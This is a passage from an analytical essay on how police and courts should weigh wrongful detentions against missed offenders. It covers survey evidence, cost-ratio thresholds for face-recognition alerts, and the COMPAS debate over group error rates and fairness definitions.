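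Jane Bambauer and Andrea Roth, also law professors, independently had the same idea. To test whether prison sentences are out of proportion to the harm that crimes do, they ran a survey for *From Damage Caps to Decarceration* (2021). They showed each respondent a description or video of prison life, presented one crime, and asked for the longest time the respondent would spend in prison to prevent that crime from happening to them.

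| Crime | Median answer | Answer at the 75th percentile | Share answering less than a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A punch that leaves a bruise | 10 minutes | 5 days | 61% |
| An attack with a baseball bat that causes temporary blindness | 1 month | 6 months | 23% |
| A burglar takes an $800 camera while the owner is out | None | 2 days | 67% |
| The same burglary while the owner is in the backyard | 1 hour | 3 days | 59% |

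Nearly half of the 1,200 responses failed a check for careless answers, leaving 641. Even so, both surveys gave a month of detention as the equivalent of a serious assault, which is some reason to trust that figure.

Answers varied widely around the median, though. A quarter of the people who read about the baseball bat attack would have spent six months or more in prison to avoid it, so for them 30 days in prison is at most a sixth as bad as the attack. Another 23 per cent would not have spent even one day in prison to avoid it, so for them 30 days is more than 30 times as bad. A police force that wanted to adopt the public's values would have to decide whose values to use. Bambauer and Roth also found that women and Black respondents were more willing than others to suffer the attack to stay out of prison, whereas Stevenson and Mayson found little difference by race or gender.

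### What detention does to people

Survey respondents can only imagine most of the consequences of detention. Researchers have measured some of them, but simply comparing people in jail with people on bail is misleading because judges tend to detain the people they consider riskier. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang avoided this problem in *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (2016 working paper, published in a journal in 2018) by using differences between judges. Courts assign bail cases more or less at random, and some judges detain many more people than others. One defendant can therefore be detained and a similar one released because they came before different judges, and a difference in what happens to them later is probably due to the detention.

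The data came from Philadelphia and Miami. Detention made a conviction more likely, mainly because more defendants pleaded guilty. Detention also reduced formal employment, earnings and the receipt of public benefits, according to *Comments and Discussion* (Miller, 2021), which summarises the published results. The economists' explanation is that people in jail have less bargaining power with prosecutors, and that the resulting conviction hurts them in the job market.

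For an innocent person, the guilty pleas are the most worrying result. *Distortion of Justice* (Stevenson, 2016) used a similar design and found that detention raised the likelihood of conviction by 13 per cent. The extra convictions came from defendants who would otherwise have been acquitted or had their charges dropped. *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention* (Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson, 2016) explains that in minor cases, a defendant who pleads guilty may be able to go home sooner than one who insists on his innocence. A wrongful arrest can therefore lead to a wrongful conviction without any further mistake about the evidence. Survey respondents comparing a day in jail with a burglary probably don't think of this, so the survey figures likely understate the harm of a detention long enough to include a plea offer.

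Dobbie and Yang (2021) note that many of the costs of detention arise even when it is brief and doesn't end in a conviction. Nam-Sonenstein (2024), in *Research roundup*, concludes that jail increases both crime and missed court dates from the first day. The roundup comes from the Prison Policy Initiative, which campaigns against incarceration, and Dobbie, Goldin and Yang found instead that detention reduced missed court dates. Their result is more reliable because they used chance assignment.

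Their results on crime bear on the cost of a missed offender. Detention reduced crime before trial, since people in jail have few opportunities to offend, but it had no net effect on future crime, apparently because the defendants offended more afterwards. This suggests that jail delays crime more than it prevents it, but the finding applies only to defendants whom some judges would detain and others release. It doesn't show that releasing an obviously dangerous defendant is harmless.

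### How the public weighs the two errors

Instead of estimating the harms, a government could ask people what the ratio should be. *Error Aversions and Due Process* (Garrett and Mitchell, 2023) drew on surveys of more than 12,000 Americans, and most respondents didn't share Blackstone's view. According to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent*, 63 per cent considered a false conviction and a false acquittal equally harmful. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents gave that answer, as did at least half of respondents whether the crime was rape or drunk driving.

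Taken literally, "equally bad" means a cost ratio of 1, and juries would convict whenever guilt was slightly more likely than not. Most respondents probably didn't mean that, since "equally bad" is also the comfortable middle option for someone who has never had to think about the question. But the answers do predict how people vote. In a mock trial that Garrett and Mitchell describe, where everyone saw the same evidence, 58 per cent of the people who most wanted to avoid false acquittals voted to convict, compared with 25 per cent of those who most wanted to avoid false convictions. In a later experiment, a defense lawyer reminded mock jurors of Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The reminder made no difference to people already inclined to convict.

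People's views on the two errors also correlate with their views on police powers. The Cato Institute's *Blackstone's Ratio* reports a 2015 poll in which about seven in ten Americans who prioritized protecting the innocent opposed routine car searches during minor traffic stops, or searches of suspected drug dealers' homes without a court order. Those who prioritized punishing the guilty were evenly split.

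Other ways of asking produce quite different ratios. Nicholas Scurich, a psychologist, used the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose rules without knowing their own position under them. As background to the study, the American Judges Association's *Better to Let a Guilty Man Go Free?* (2015) explains that jurists have long considered false convictions the worse error, while college students seemed largely indifferent. Bambauer and Roth report the study's median answers. Respondents who thought false convictions were worse would rather suffer five violent assaults than spend one day in prison, while those who thought false acquittals were worse would spend 30 days in prison to avoid one assault. Measured in assaults, the two groups' valuations of a day in prison differ by a factor of 150.

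In the blog post *What Priority The Innocent?* (2024), the economist Robin Hanson reports an informal poll in which the median answer was that about eight guilty people should go free to save one innocent person from conviction. Treating a wrongful conviction as eight times as bad as a missed offender implies convicting only when the probability of guilt is above 89 per cent. Hanson doubts that such large ratios make sense once the losses from crime are counted.

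People may also care more about innocent people than they say. Three online experiments with a total of 2,492 participants tested this using invented laws that ban an innocent activity because offenders often do it. In one example, most people who come back from a certain desert belong to a violent cult, so a parliament considers making it a crime to enter the country from there. Participants saw how many innocent travellers the law would catch and how many cult members it would miss, then said whether it should pass. In the first experiment, approval fell as the share of innocent people caught rose, but the share of offenders missed had no measurable effect. In the second, the share of offenders missed had a weak effect.

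In the first two experiments, innocent people outnumbered offenders, so the same percentage meant more innocent people than offenders. The third experiment corrected for this by drawing the numbers of innocent people caught, offenders caught and offenders missed from the same range, 0 to 100. The correlation with approval was −0.26 for innocent people caught and −0.11 for offenders missed, so catching an innocent person counted roughly 2.4 times as much as missing an offender. But the correlation for offenders caught was 0.20, and using it instead gives a cost ratio of only about 1.3.

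The evidence therefore doesn't give police forces one cost ratio that represents the public's view, but it does rule out some figures as the typical person's view. No method produced a median ratio anywhere near 100 for the cost of a false conviction relative to a false acquittal.

### What a missed offender costs

The cost of a false negative is only the harm that acting would have prevented. If cameras fail to flag a wanted man on Monday and officers arrest him at home on Thursday, the miss left him free for three days, and its cost is whatever harm he did in that time. The estimate shouldn't include all the crimes he might commit in his lifetime, because most of that risk would have been the same if the cameras had flagged him.

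The survey figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose an alert would have brought the man's arrest forward by a month, and that his risk of a violent offense in that month is 2.5 per cent, as it was for the highest risk group. If a violent offense is as bad as 30 days in jail, the expected harm from missing him is 0.025 × 30 = 0.75 jail-days, or 18 hours. If the police would otherwise never have found him and the same monthly risk lasted five years, the expected harm is 45 jail-days. People on a watchlist may be much more or less dangerous than that group, and some are wanted for nonviolent crimes. The estimate also leaves out the victim of the original crime, who may want to see the man in court whether or not he offends again.

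The cost of a miss, and the cost of a wrongful arrest that leaves the real offender free, both depend on how good the police are at finding people by other means. Let *q* be the chance that, if officers leave this man alone, they will go on to catch the offender anyway. Let L be the harm if the offender is never caught, and let W be the harm that an arrest does to an innocent man. Leaving the right man alone then costs (1 − *q*) × L, while arresting the wrong man and closing the case costs W + *q* × L. The cost ratio is

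(W + *q* × L) ÷ ((1 − *q*) × L)

If W and L are equal, ignoring other ways of catching the offender gives a ratio of 1 and a threshold of 50 per cent. If *q* is 0.8 and the police keep looking after a wrongful arrest, the ratio is 5 and the threshold 83 per cent. If they close the case, the ratio is 9 and the threshold 90 per cent. A force that is good at ordinary detective work should therefore set a higher threshold for arresting someone on an alert, since it is more likely to catch the offender anyway if it waits.

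### What a wrongful stop, arrest or detention costs

The cost of a wrongful detention, the other half of the ratio, depends on what officers do to the wrong person. The table below keeps the cost of a miss at 0.75 jail-days and assumes that harm is proportional to time detained.

| Action against the wrong person | Harm in jail-days | Cost ratio | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
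| A five-minute check | 0.0035 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| The same check, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious injury | 0.0335 | 0.045 | 4.3% |
| One day in jail | 1 | 1.3 | 57% |
| Three days in jail | 3 | 4 | 80% |
| A month in jail | 30 | 40 | 98% |

The software and the offender are the same in every row. If a police force sets one threshold for its alerts without saying what officers may do when they receive one, that threshold can't be right for every row.

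The second row includes an invented 1 in 1,000 chance of serious injury from force. If a serious injury is as bad as 30 days in jail, that chance adds 43 minutes of jail to the expected harm of a five-minute check. In the invented crowd of a million, fewer than 1 per cent of alerts scoring between 0.50 and 0.60 were correct. Checking the people flagged by those alerts passes the test in the first row but fails it in the second. Death is harder to include because the survey method can't measure how bad it is compared with jail. If we counted it as 30 years in jail, a 1 in 100,000 chance of it would add more than two and a half hours. None of these figures estimates how often officers actually use force after an alert.

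A five-minute police stop may also be worse than five minutes in jail, especially in public or for someone who has been stopped many times before. Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*, in which both pairs of survey researchers discuss their method, says that other researchers have used it to study police stops, arrests and false accusations, and that many participants would rather be the victim of various crimes than go through these experiences. It also acknowledges that the method measures only harm to the person directly affected, and that people may not be able to imagine an experience accurately.

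The table assigns no harm to arresting the right person, which is reasonable if a court has already ordered the arrest. If officers are holding someone only because of what he might do, Stevenson and Mayson's rule applies and his own suffering counts. Each day in jail then causes 1 jail-day of harm and prevents only 0.75, so no degree of certainty would justify it.

### Epps's attack on Blackstone

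Using any cost ratio above 1 means accepting more errors in total to make fewer errors against innocent people. In the invented court, the stricter verdicts spare eight innocent people but raise the number of wrong verdicts from 103 to 187.

The law professor Daniel Epps questions whether this kind of trade is worth making. In his reply to critics, *One Last Word on the Blackstone Principle*, he defines the principle as an instruction to minimise false convictions even if that means more false acquittals and more errors overall. He had argued in the *Harvard Law Review* that its benefits don't clearly outweigh its harms. Part of his case is that if everybody knows courts acquit many guilty people, an acquittal does less to clear an innocent person's name. Voters who believe that defendants already get the benefit of every doubt may also have less sympathy for them and support harsher sentences.

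His critics answered on several grounds. *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice*, a note in the *Virginia Law Review*, points out that nobody wants courts to acquit exactly ten guilty defendants for each innocent one they convict. The number stands for a general preference, so showing that ten is arbitrary doesn't refute that preference. Epps's reply also discusses arguments about equality and political structure. A defender of the principle can argue that the people police arrest are often poor and have little influence over the laws, and that a rule in their favour offsets some of that disadvantage.

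Estimates of the harm from false acquittals are also weak. *Reducing Error* (2018) criticises Laudan's argument about freed offenders for extrapolating both error rates from admittedly meagre data and then calling for the imprisonment of many more people.

Epps is right that a preference for the innocent needs a better justification than an old proverb. His objection is strongest against a fixed ratio of errors, which DeKay had already given good reasons to drop. It is weaker against a cost ratio calculated for a particular action, because that calculation already counts the harm that missed offenders do. The side effects he describes, such as doubt about acquittals, also come mostly from trials and verdicts, and there is no trial or verdict when officers don't stop someone.

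### How much the ratio matters

The estimates vary so widely that a force should test several ratios before choosing one. The table below applies four ratios to the invented crowd, one score band at a time.

| Cost ratio | Act when the probability exceeds | Wrong people per 1,000 actions at that probability | Scores that qualify | Wanted people found | Innocent people affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
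| 1 | 50% | 500 | Above 0.70 | 70 | 10 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 91 | Above 0.80 | 40 | 1 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 10 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 1 | None | 0 | 0 |

A rough estimate of how many times worse a wrongful arrest is than a miss is often good enough. There are about 3.3 correct alerts for every wrong one in the score band from 0.70 to 0.80, and 40 for every wrong one above 0.80. Any ratio between 3.3 and 40 therefore leads to the same threshold of 0.80, so people who put the ratio at five can agree on what to do with people who put it at 30. Narrower score bands would shrink that range somewhat. The exact ratio matters most near the ends of the range, and at 41 the police would have to stop acting on the alerts altogether.

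Real alerts can be tested in the same way, but only on average. About 97 per cent of the alerts in the Western Australian trial were correct, which is enough at a ratio of 10 but not at 100. The Metropolitan Police's 99.5 per cent in 2024–25 is enough at 100 but not at 1,000. A force would also struggle to prove that it met the strictest standard. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one alert in 1,000 is wrong, it would need about 3,000 alerts in a row without an error, and the Metropolitan Police had 2,077 alerts in that year.

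## When error rates differ between groups

After a police force chooses a cost ratio, it still has to check how its threshold affects different groups. A system may flag innocent members of one group more often because a larger share of that group are real targets. It may also do so because it is less accurate for some people, so that a score of 0.7 indicates a good match in one group and a doubtful one in another. A better system can correct misleading scores, but the difference in base rates would remain. Most of the argument about group error rates began with a tool used in courts, and both sides accepted the same figures.

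### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is commercial software that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to offend again. Judges in several US states use it in decisions about bail. Race isn't one of its inputs. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years, and called the software biased against black people. It treated a score of 5 or more as high risk. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, sets out the figures:

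| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, but scored high risk (false positive rate) | 44.9% (805 of 1,795) | 23.5% (349 of 1,488) |
| New arrest, but scored low risk (false negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |

Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied, also correctly, that a given score meant the same thing for everyone. *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) reports that among defendants who scored 7, the police rearrested 60 per cent of those who were white and 61 per cent of those who were black. Precision was similar too, as ProPublica's counts imply that about 63 per cent of black defendants with high-risk scores, and 59 per cent of white ones, were rearrested.

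The two sides were using different definitions of fairness, and researchers have since given them names:

| Definition | What must be equal across groups |
|---|---|
| Calibration within groups | The share of real targets among people with the same score, which must also match the score |
| Predictive parity | Precision |
| Error rate balance | The false positive rate and the false negative rate |
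| Statistical parity | The share of each group that the system flags |

Few people defend statistical parity in crime prediction, because even a system that made no mistakes would violate it whenever base rates differed. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity if one group's scores cluster just above the threshold while another's are far above it.

### Why base rates force the gap

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that COMPAS could not have satisfied both sides. The proof needs only a little algebra. Take a group of N people with base rate *b*, and write TPR for the true positive rate, FPR for the false positive rate and PPV for precision. The system correctly flags N × *b* × TPR people. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the N × (1 − *b*) innocent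 people gives

FPR = [*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Suppose precision and the true positive rate are both 0.8, and each group has 1,000 people:

| | Base rate of 30% | Base rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 300 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 240 | 80 |
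| Wrong flags | 60 | 20 |
| Innocent people | 700 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 8.6% | 2.2% |

An innocent person in the first column's group is almost four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in the other group. Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 2.2 per cent to match makes the groups unequal in another way. If precision stays at 0.8, the system can find only 62 of the first group's 300 real targets. If the system still finds 240, its precision in that group has to rise to 94 per cent, and a flag in the other group is then more than three times as likely to be wrong.

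In Broward County, police rearrested 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants. Those base rates alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants. It was actually 1.9 times as high, mainly because the same cut-off flagged 72 per cent of the black defendants who were rearrested, compared with 52 per cent of the white defendants who were. Chouldechova found that the false positive rate was higher for black defendants at every cut-off, including the stricter one of 7 that some of ProPublica's critics preferred.

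*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for the scores themselves, without any threshold. Unless a method predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal, it cannot meet three conditions at once: calibration within groups, the same average score for innocent people in both groups, and the same average score for real targets in both groups.

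A short calculation shows why. In a calibrated system, a group's average score equals its base rate. If real targets average *y* and innocent people average *x*, then *b* × *y* + (1 − *b*) × *x* = *b*, which rearranges to

*x* = [*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)] × (1 − *y*)

Two groups with different base rates can have the same *x* and *y* only if prediction is perfect, with *y* equal to 1 and *x* equal to 0. If real targets average 0.8, innocent people average 0.086 at a base rate of 30 per cent and 0.022 at 10 per cent, as in the table. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it predicts almost perfectly or the base rates are almost equal. The theorem applies to estimates by judges and police officers as well as by software.

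The same relationship holds for watchlist cameras, where the base rate *b* is so small that *b* ÷ (1 − *b*) is nearly equal to *b*. If wanted people are three times as common among one group's passers-by as among another's, a system with the same precision and true positive rate for both groups must wrongly flag innocent members of the first group about three times as often.

### What equal false positive rates cost

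Corbett-Davies and colleagues asked which rule a court should use to prevent as much violent crime as possible without detaining too many people. They count each violent crime prevented as 1 and subtract a fixed amount, *c*, for each person detained. The rule that scores highest is to detain everyone whose probability of violent crime is above *c*, whatever group they belong to. The threshold *c* is the same as D ÷ H from the jail surveys.

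They then added the requirement that false positive rates be equal, and proved that the best rule now needs a separate threshold for each group. If the single threshold is a 20 per cent risk and one group has the higher false positive rate, the court might close the gap by releasing members of that group at 22 per cent and detaining members of the other group at 18 per cent. It would then be releasing people who are more dangerous than some of those it detains.

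To measure the price, they used the records of 3,377 Broward County defendants and built their own risk model, which was slightly more accurate than COMPAS and did not include race. Every rule had to detain 30 per cent of the defendants:

| Requirement | Rise in violent crime by released defendants | Detainees whom the single threshold would release |
|---|---|---|
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
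| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 4% | 10% |

The single threshold also has a drawback, since it detained 40 per cent of black defendants but 18 per cent of white defendants. Among those with no later arrest for a violent crime, it detained 32 per cent of black defendants and 14 per cent of white defendants.

The 7 per cent figure depends on every rule detaining 30 per cent of defendants. A court could instead narrow the gap by releasing more black defendants without jailing anyone extra, which would probably raise crime somewhat but would also reduce the harm of detention. The result also does not justify detaining so many people, or show where a single threshold for everybody should be set. Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative in such decisions is between 2.6 and 15 or more times as harmful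 as a false positive, which would put the threshold between 28 per cent and 6 per cent. The survey respondents who compared jail with crime would set it far higher.

### Why error rates can differ under one threshold

One threshold can produce different error rates between groups for reasons other than base rates. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines giving each person a weighted coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, then assigning people to two rooms. The algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50 per cent.

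| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins (chance of heads) | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Tails people wrongly predicted heads | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Heads people wrongly predicted tails | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |

Both rooms have the same base rate, the label is the best possible evidence, and the algorithm does not use the room as an input. Room B gets more errors because its coins are closer to 50/50.

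A group's false positive rate reflects the treatment of marginal people, whose probabilities are right at the threshold, but also of everyone further away, including people whom almost any threshold would flag. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Because of it, comparing false positive rates can't show whether a court or police force held two groups to the same standard, even when the rates are equal.

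### The case for equal error rates

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), law professor Deborah Hellman defends a version of ProPublica's measure. She starts from the difference between belief and action. In her example, a mother finds a bat in her house. Her baby almost certainly doesn't have rabies, but the pediatrician recommends rabies shots because the disease is fatal without early treatment.

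Calibration and equal precision ensure only that a score supports the same belief about members of both groups. Hellman argues that fairness mostly concerns how people are treated, so a measure of fairness should be based on the errors. She proposes comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate between groups. This ratio compares rates, whereas the error ratio in Blackstone's sentence counts people. In Broward County, her ratio was 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, so the tool erred towards suspicion of black defendants and leniency towards white defendants. She doesn't claim that this proves unfairness, but considers it a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the tool makes an earlier injustice worse.

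Hellman's argument is weak where it infers unequal values from unequal errors. She takes Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio to mean that a false conviction matters ten times as much as a false acquittal, a reading DeKay showed to be mistaken. In the coin example, her ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, though nobody cares less about the people in room A. Unequal ratios give a court good reason to inspect its data, but they are poor evidence of what its threshold implies about the value of each group's liberty.

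A different argument starts from the burden on innocent people. Chouldechova calculates how much more punishment one group receives, on average, when everyone above a threshold gets a harsher penalty. The calculation multiplies the difference between the penalties by the difference between the groups' flagging rates. Suppose a court jailed every high-risk defendant in Broward County for 30 days and sent everyone else home. Black defendants who had no new arrest would spend an average of 13.5 days in jail, and white defendants who had none would spend 7.1. Equal precision does not remove this difference of about six days.

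### The case against

The philosopher Long replies that the innocent person who complains is mistaken about the risk. He imagines a teacher who grades two classes equally well, so that a B is correct 80 per cent of the time in both.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Bs the teacher gives | 10 | 20 |
| Wrong Bs | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A papers that get a B | 10% | 40% |

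A student in class 2 who deserved an A but got a B complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as he would have been in class 1. Long thinks he is mistaken, since the same paper would have received the same grade in either class, and every B had a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. The argument has three premises:

1. A higher false positive rate in your group gives you no reason to wish you belonged to the other group.
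2. If you have no such reason, you have no complaint about the fairness of the procedure.
3. If nobody in the group has a complaint, the procedure isn't unfair to the group.

The first premise is the doubtful one. It is true if the student takes his paper with him when he changes class, but a student who knows only that he deserves an A, and hasn't yet written the paper, would rather be in class 1 if A students there write papers that are easier to recognise. This second comparison matters for race because a person can't change race and keep everything else the same. If a black defendant had lived a similar life as a white man, he might have fewer past arrests simply because the police would have patrolled his neighbourhood less. His complaint would then be about what goes into the score. Equalising false positive rates addresses that complaint only indirectly, though Long accepts that unequal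 rates can be a symptom of this kind of unfairness.

Long also argues that the principle leads to absurd results elsewhere. If a city gave cash to people at high risk of arrest, equal false positive rates would require a higher threshold for black residents, so some of them would get nothing while white residents at the same risk got paid. A defender can answer that the principle applies only to burdens, but that answer relies mostly on the harm of a wrongful detention, which the cost ratio already measures.

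Sandra Mayson, who co-wrote the jail survey, objects to treating equally risky people differently, because she thinks a tool that sorts people by anything other than risk is no longer assessing risk. In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), she supposes that a tool equalises error rates by labelling white defendants high risk at 15 per cent and black defendants at 25 per cent. A person with a 20 per cent risk is then labelled high risk if he is white but not if he is black. Equalising error rates means grouping people by what they will eventually do, which nobody knows when the court decides and which depends partly on chance.

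Only part of this carries over to face recognition. Whether a defendant will offend next year may not be settled yet, but the man in front of the camera already either is or isn't the person on the watchlist, although the officer approaching him can't tell which.

Mayson also objects on practical grounds that equal error rates can leave the disadvantaged group worse off. If a tool misses half the future offenders in each group, it misses more people in the group with more offenders. People often commit crimes close to home, so the victims may belong to the same group. In the invented example, cutting the higher false positive rate to 2.2 per cent at the same precision spares 44 innocent people and misses 178 more real targets. The group loses overall if wrongly flagging an innocent person is less than about four times as bad as missing a real target.

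### Does coercion strengthen the innocent person's claim?

Coercion strengthens the claim in two ways. First, if a wrongful detention does more harm to members of one group, the ordinary formula gives that group a higher threshold. Long thinks this may be true of black defendants in the United States, who are also overrepresented among people exonerated after wrongful convictions. If the cost ratio is 4 in general but a wrongful detention is 50 per cent worse for one group, that group's ratio is 6, and its threshold rises from 80 to 86 per cent. Second, the harm of each error may grow with the number of errors. In a neighbourhood where the police have wrongly detained one innocent adult in twelve, people may stop reporting crimes or giving evidence. Both arguments require evidence of the extra harm, and unequal false positive rates aren't enough on their own.

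A single probability threshold also lets the police act on weaker evidence against members of a group with a high base rate, because their starting probability is higher. An innocent member can fairly object that other people's crimes have lowered the amount of evidence the police need to coerce him. Unlike someone who signs up for film recommendations, he never agreed to be judged by what similar people do.

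If officers required the same strength of evidence (the same likelihood ratio) against everyone, and the instrument worked equally well on both groups, the false positive rates would be equal. Jung and colleagues reached the same rule in their model because it gives everybody the same reason to obey the law. But precision would differ. If the instrument flags 80 per cent of real targets and 2.2 per cent of innocent people in both groups, 94 per cent of flags are correct where the base rate is 30 per cent, and 80 per cent where it is 10 per cent. To use coercion only against people who meet a minimum probability of being real targets, the police would have to hold both groups to the stricter evidence requirement needed for the group with the lower base rate. Some real targets in the other group would go free as a result.

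This tradeoff is reasonable for an arrest based on a face match, where the strength of the evidence is separate from the share of wanted people in the crowd. A police force can use the base rate for the whole crowd and ignore the rates for each ethnic group. Ignoring group base rates is much harder with COMPAS, because a past arrest is partly evidence about the individual and partly a product of how the police treat their neighbourhood.

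### Changing what the score triggers

Equalising the errors matters less if each error does less harm. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest keeping a single threshold but collecting better data, raising the threshold for everyone, and replacing jail with community supervision. Mayson goes further and argues that the normal response to high risk should be support, such as help with housing, work or treatment, with detention only for the few people who pose an acute threat. A higher false positive rate among black defendants would then mean more of them got help they didn't strictly need.

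Mayson describes a court program in Philadelphia, where she once volunteered, for people leaving prison at medium to high risk of committing violent crime. Judges ask participants what they need, and a team helps them find jobs and homes or recover driving licences. Over 11 years, 15 per cent of participants were arrested again or lost their parole, compared with 35.8 per cent of similar people outside the program. Participants may have been more motivated than the comparison group, so the program may not have caused the whole difference. She also warns that police programs that promise both help and punishment tend to deliver only the punishment.

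When a camera alert flags a man as having an outstanding warrant, offering him support can't replace arresting him. The equivalent is for police to check the image again and then talk to him before deciding whether to arrest him, so that a higher rate of false alerts for one group doesn't lead to more arrests of its members.

### Arrests are not crimes

All the Broward County figures count a new arrest as a new offence. Suppose 20 per cent of each of two groups commit a crime, and the police arrest no innocent people but catch half of the offenders in one group and a quarter in the other. The arrest rates are then 10 and 5 per cent, and a score calibrated to arrests will rate the first group twice as dangerous on average. Someone with a 20 per cent chance of arrest has a 40 per cent chance of offending in the heavily policed group and an 80 per cent chance in the other, so a single threshold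 on arrest risk flags people in the heavily policed group at a lower chance of offending. The measured error rates are wrong too, since some of the people counted as false positives did offend without being caught.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues think this problem is smaller for violent crime, because the racial make-up of people arrested for violence roughly matches what victims report. Mayson agrees that predicting violence is better than predicting any arrest, but points out that many violent crimes never lead to an arrest and that some communities may report less of the violence they suffer. Correcting the scores would require knowing the true rates of offending, which nobody knows. She concludes that if the past data don't fairly represent a risk, the state shouldn't use that risk to justify coercion. This is a demanding rule, but Pennsylvania's sentencing commission came close to following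 it when it decided it couldn't predict violence accurately enough to give judges the scores.

Face matching mostly avoids this problem because testers can use photographs of people whose identity they know. But the watchlist still reflects past decisions about whom to look for.

### When the same score means different things

The scores discussed so far have been calibrated, at least to arrests. When scores aren't calibrated, unequal errors have a simpler explanation. Long gives the example of a score of 8 that means an 80 per cent chance of arrest for white defendants and 60 per cent for black defendants. A judge who detains everyone at 8 or above accepts a 20 per cent risk of error for a white defendant who scores 8 and a 40 per cent risk for a black defendant with the same score. The effect is the same as setting a different threshold for each group.

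Face recognition software can produce many more false matches for some ethnic groups than for others, much as witnesses tend to be worse at recognising faces of other races. Suppose, hypothetically, that a camera scans 500,000 people from each of two groups, X and Y, with 50 wanted people in each:

| | Wanted people flagged | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group X, above 0.70 | 35 | 1 | 97% |
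| Group Y, above 0.70 | 35 | 25 | 58% |
| Group X, above 0.76 | 28 | 0.1 | 99.6% |
| Group Y, above 0.76 | 25 | 1 | 96% |

At a cost ratio of 5, officers should act only when they are more than 83 per cent likely to be right. A threshold of 0.70 meets that standard for group X but falls far short of it for group Y, although both groups have the same base rate and the same threshold. Supporters and opponents of equal error rates should agree that this is unfair to group Y, because its innocent members face both a higher false positive rate and a lower standard of proof.

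To find out which cause is responsible, a police force has to compare how often alerts with the same score are correct in each group. London's ten false alerts aren't enough, because the comparison also requires the correct alerts.

### Separate thresholds, the law and a guessed label

The direct remedy is to set the threshold at 0.70 for group X and 0.76 for group Y. This holds everyone to roughly the same probability, although it looks like discrimination.

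Setting different thresholds by race is legally risky in the United States. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect that it would trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding test US courts apply under the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. They are discussing thresholds that treat equally risky people differently, so a threshold that corrects for a faulty instrument is easier to defend. Hellman argues that the law is less of an obstacle than many engineers assume, because not every use of race counts as treating people differently on the basis of race. For example, unstable housing might predict new offences among white defendants but not black ones. An algorithm that knows each defendant's race could count housing only for white defendants and become more accurate for both groups. The same reasoning might protect a correction to a face match score. But a man stopped on a score of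 0.72, when someone of another race with the same score would not have been, could still sue and might win.

There is also a practical difficulty. A court usually has a record of a defendant's race, but a camera has only a face, so software would have to guess the group before choosing the threshold. The guess would come from the same dark or blurred images that cause false matches, and some people don't fit any of the categories. The next table adds up the harm for the invented crowd, counting each missed wanted person as 1 and each false alert as 5:

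| Threshold | Wanted people found | False alerts | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 for everyone | 70 | 26 | 160 |
| 0.70 for X and 0.76 for Y, with the group always known | 60 | 2 | 50 |
| The same, with the group guessed correctly 90% of the time | 60 | 4.3 | 61 |
| 0.76 for everyone | 53 | 1.1 | 53 |

Separate thresholds are best if the software always identifies the group correctly. If it is wrong one time in ten, most of the extra false alerts come from members of group Y to whom it applies group X's threshold, and using 0.76 for everyone is better.

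### The worst-served group, or a better instrument

A single threshold, set high enough for the group that the instrument serves worst, needs no racial label and gives everyone at least the standard of proof that the cost ratio requires. In this example, it finds seven fewer wanted people than separate thresholds do. The difference would be larger if group Y were a small part of the crowd, because the police would lose many correct alerts in group X to prevent a few false ones in group Y. Wanted members of group Y would also still be the most likely to escape, which is bad for their victims.

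Testers can identify the worst-served group only if they have tested it. A threshold that is safe for black people as a whole and for women as a whole may not be safe for black women, and testers won't find out unless they check that combination.

Recalibrating the scores makes them mean the same thing in every group, but it doesn't make a poor tool more informative. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe two groups in which 20 per cent of people offend. The tool sorts one group into people with risks of 10, 20 and 40 per cent, and gives everyone in the other a score of 20 per cent. Both sets of scores are calibrated. If the court sets the threshold for detention at 30 per cent, it detains the riskiest members of the first group and nobody from the second. If it lowers the threshold to 15 per cent, it detains everyone in the second group, including the 80 per cent who would not have offended,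 but still releases the lowest-risk members of the first.

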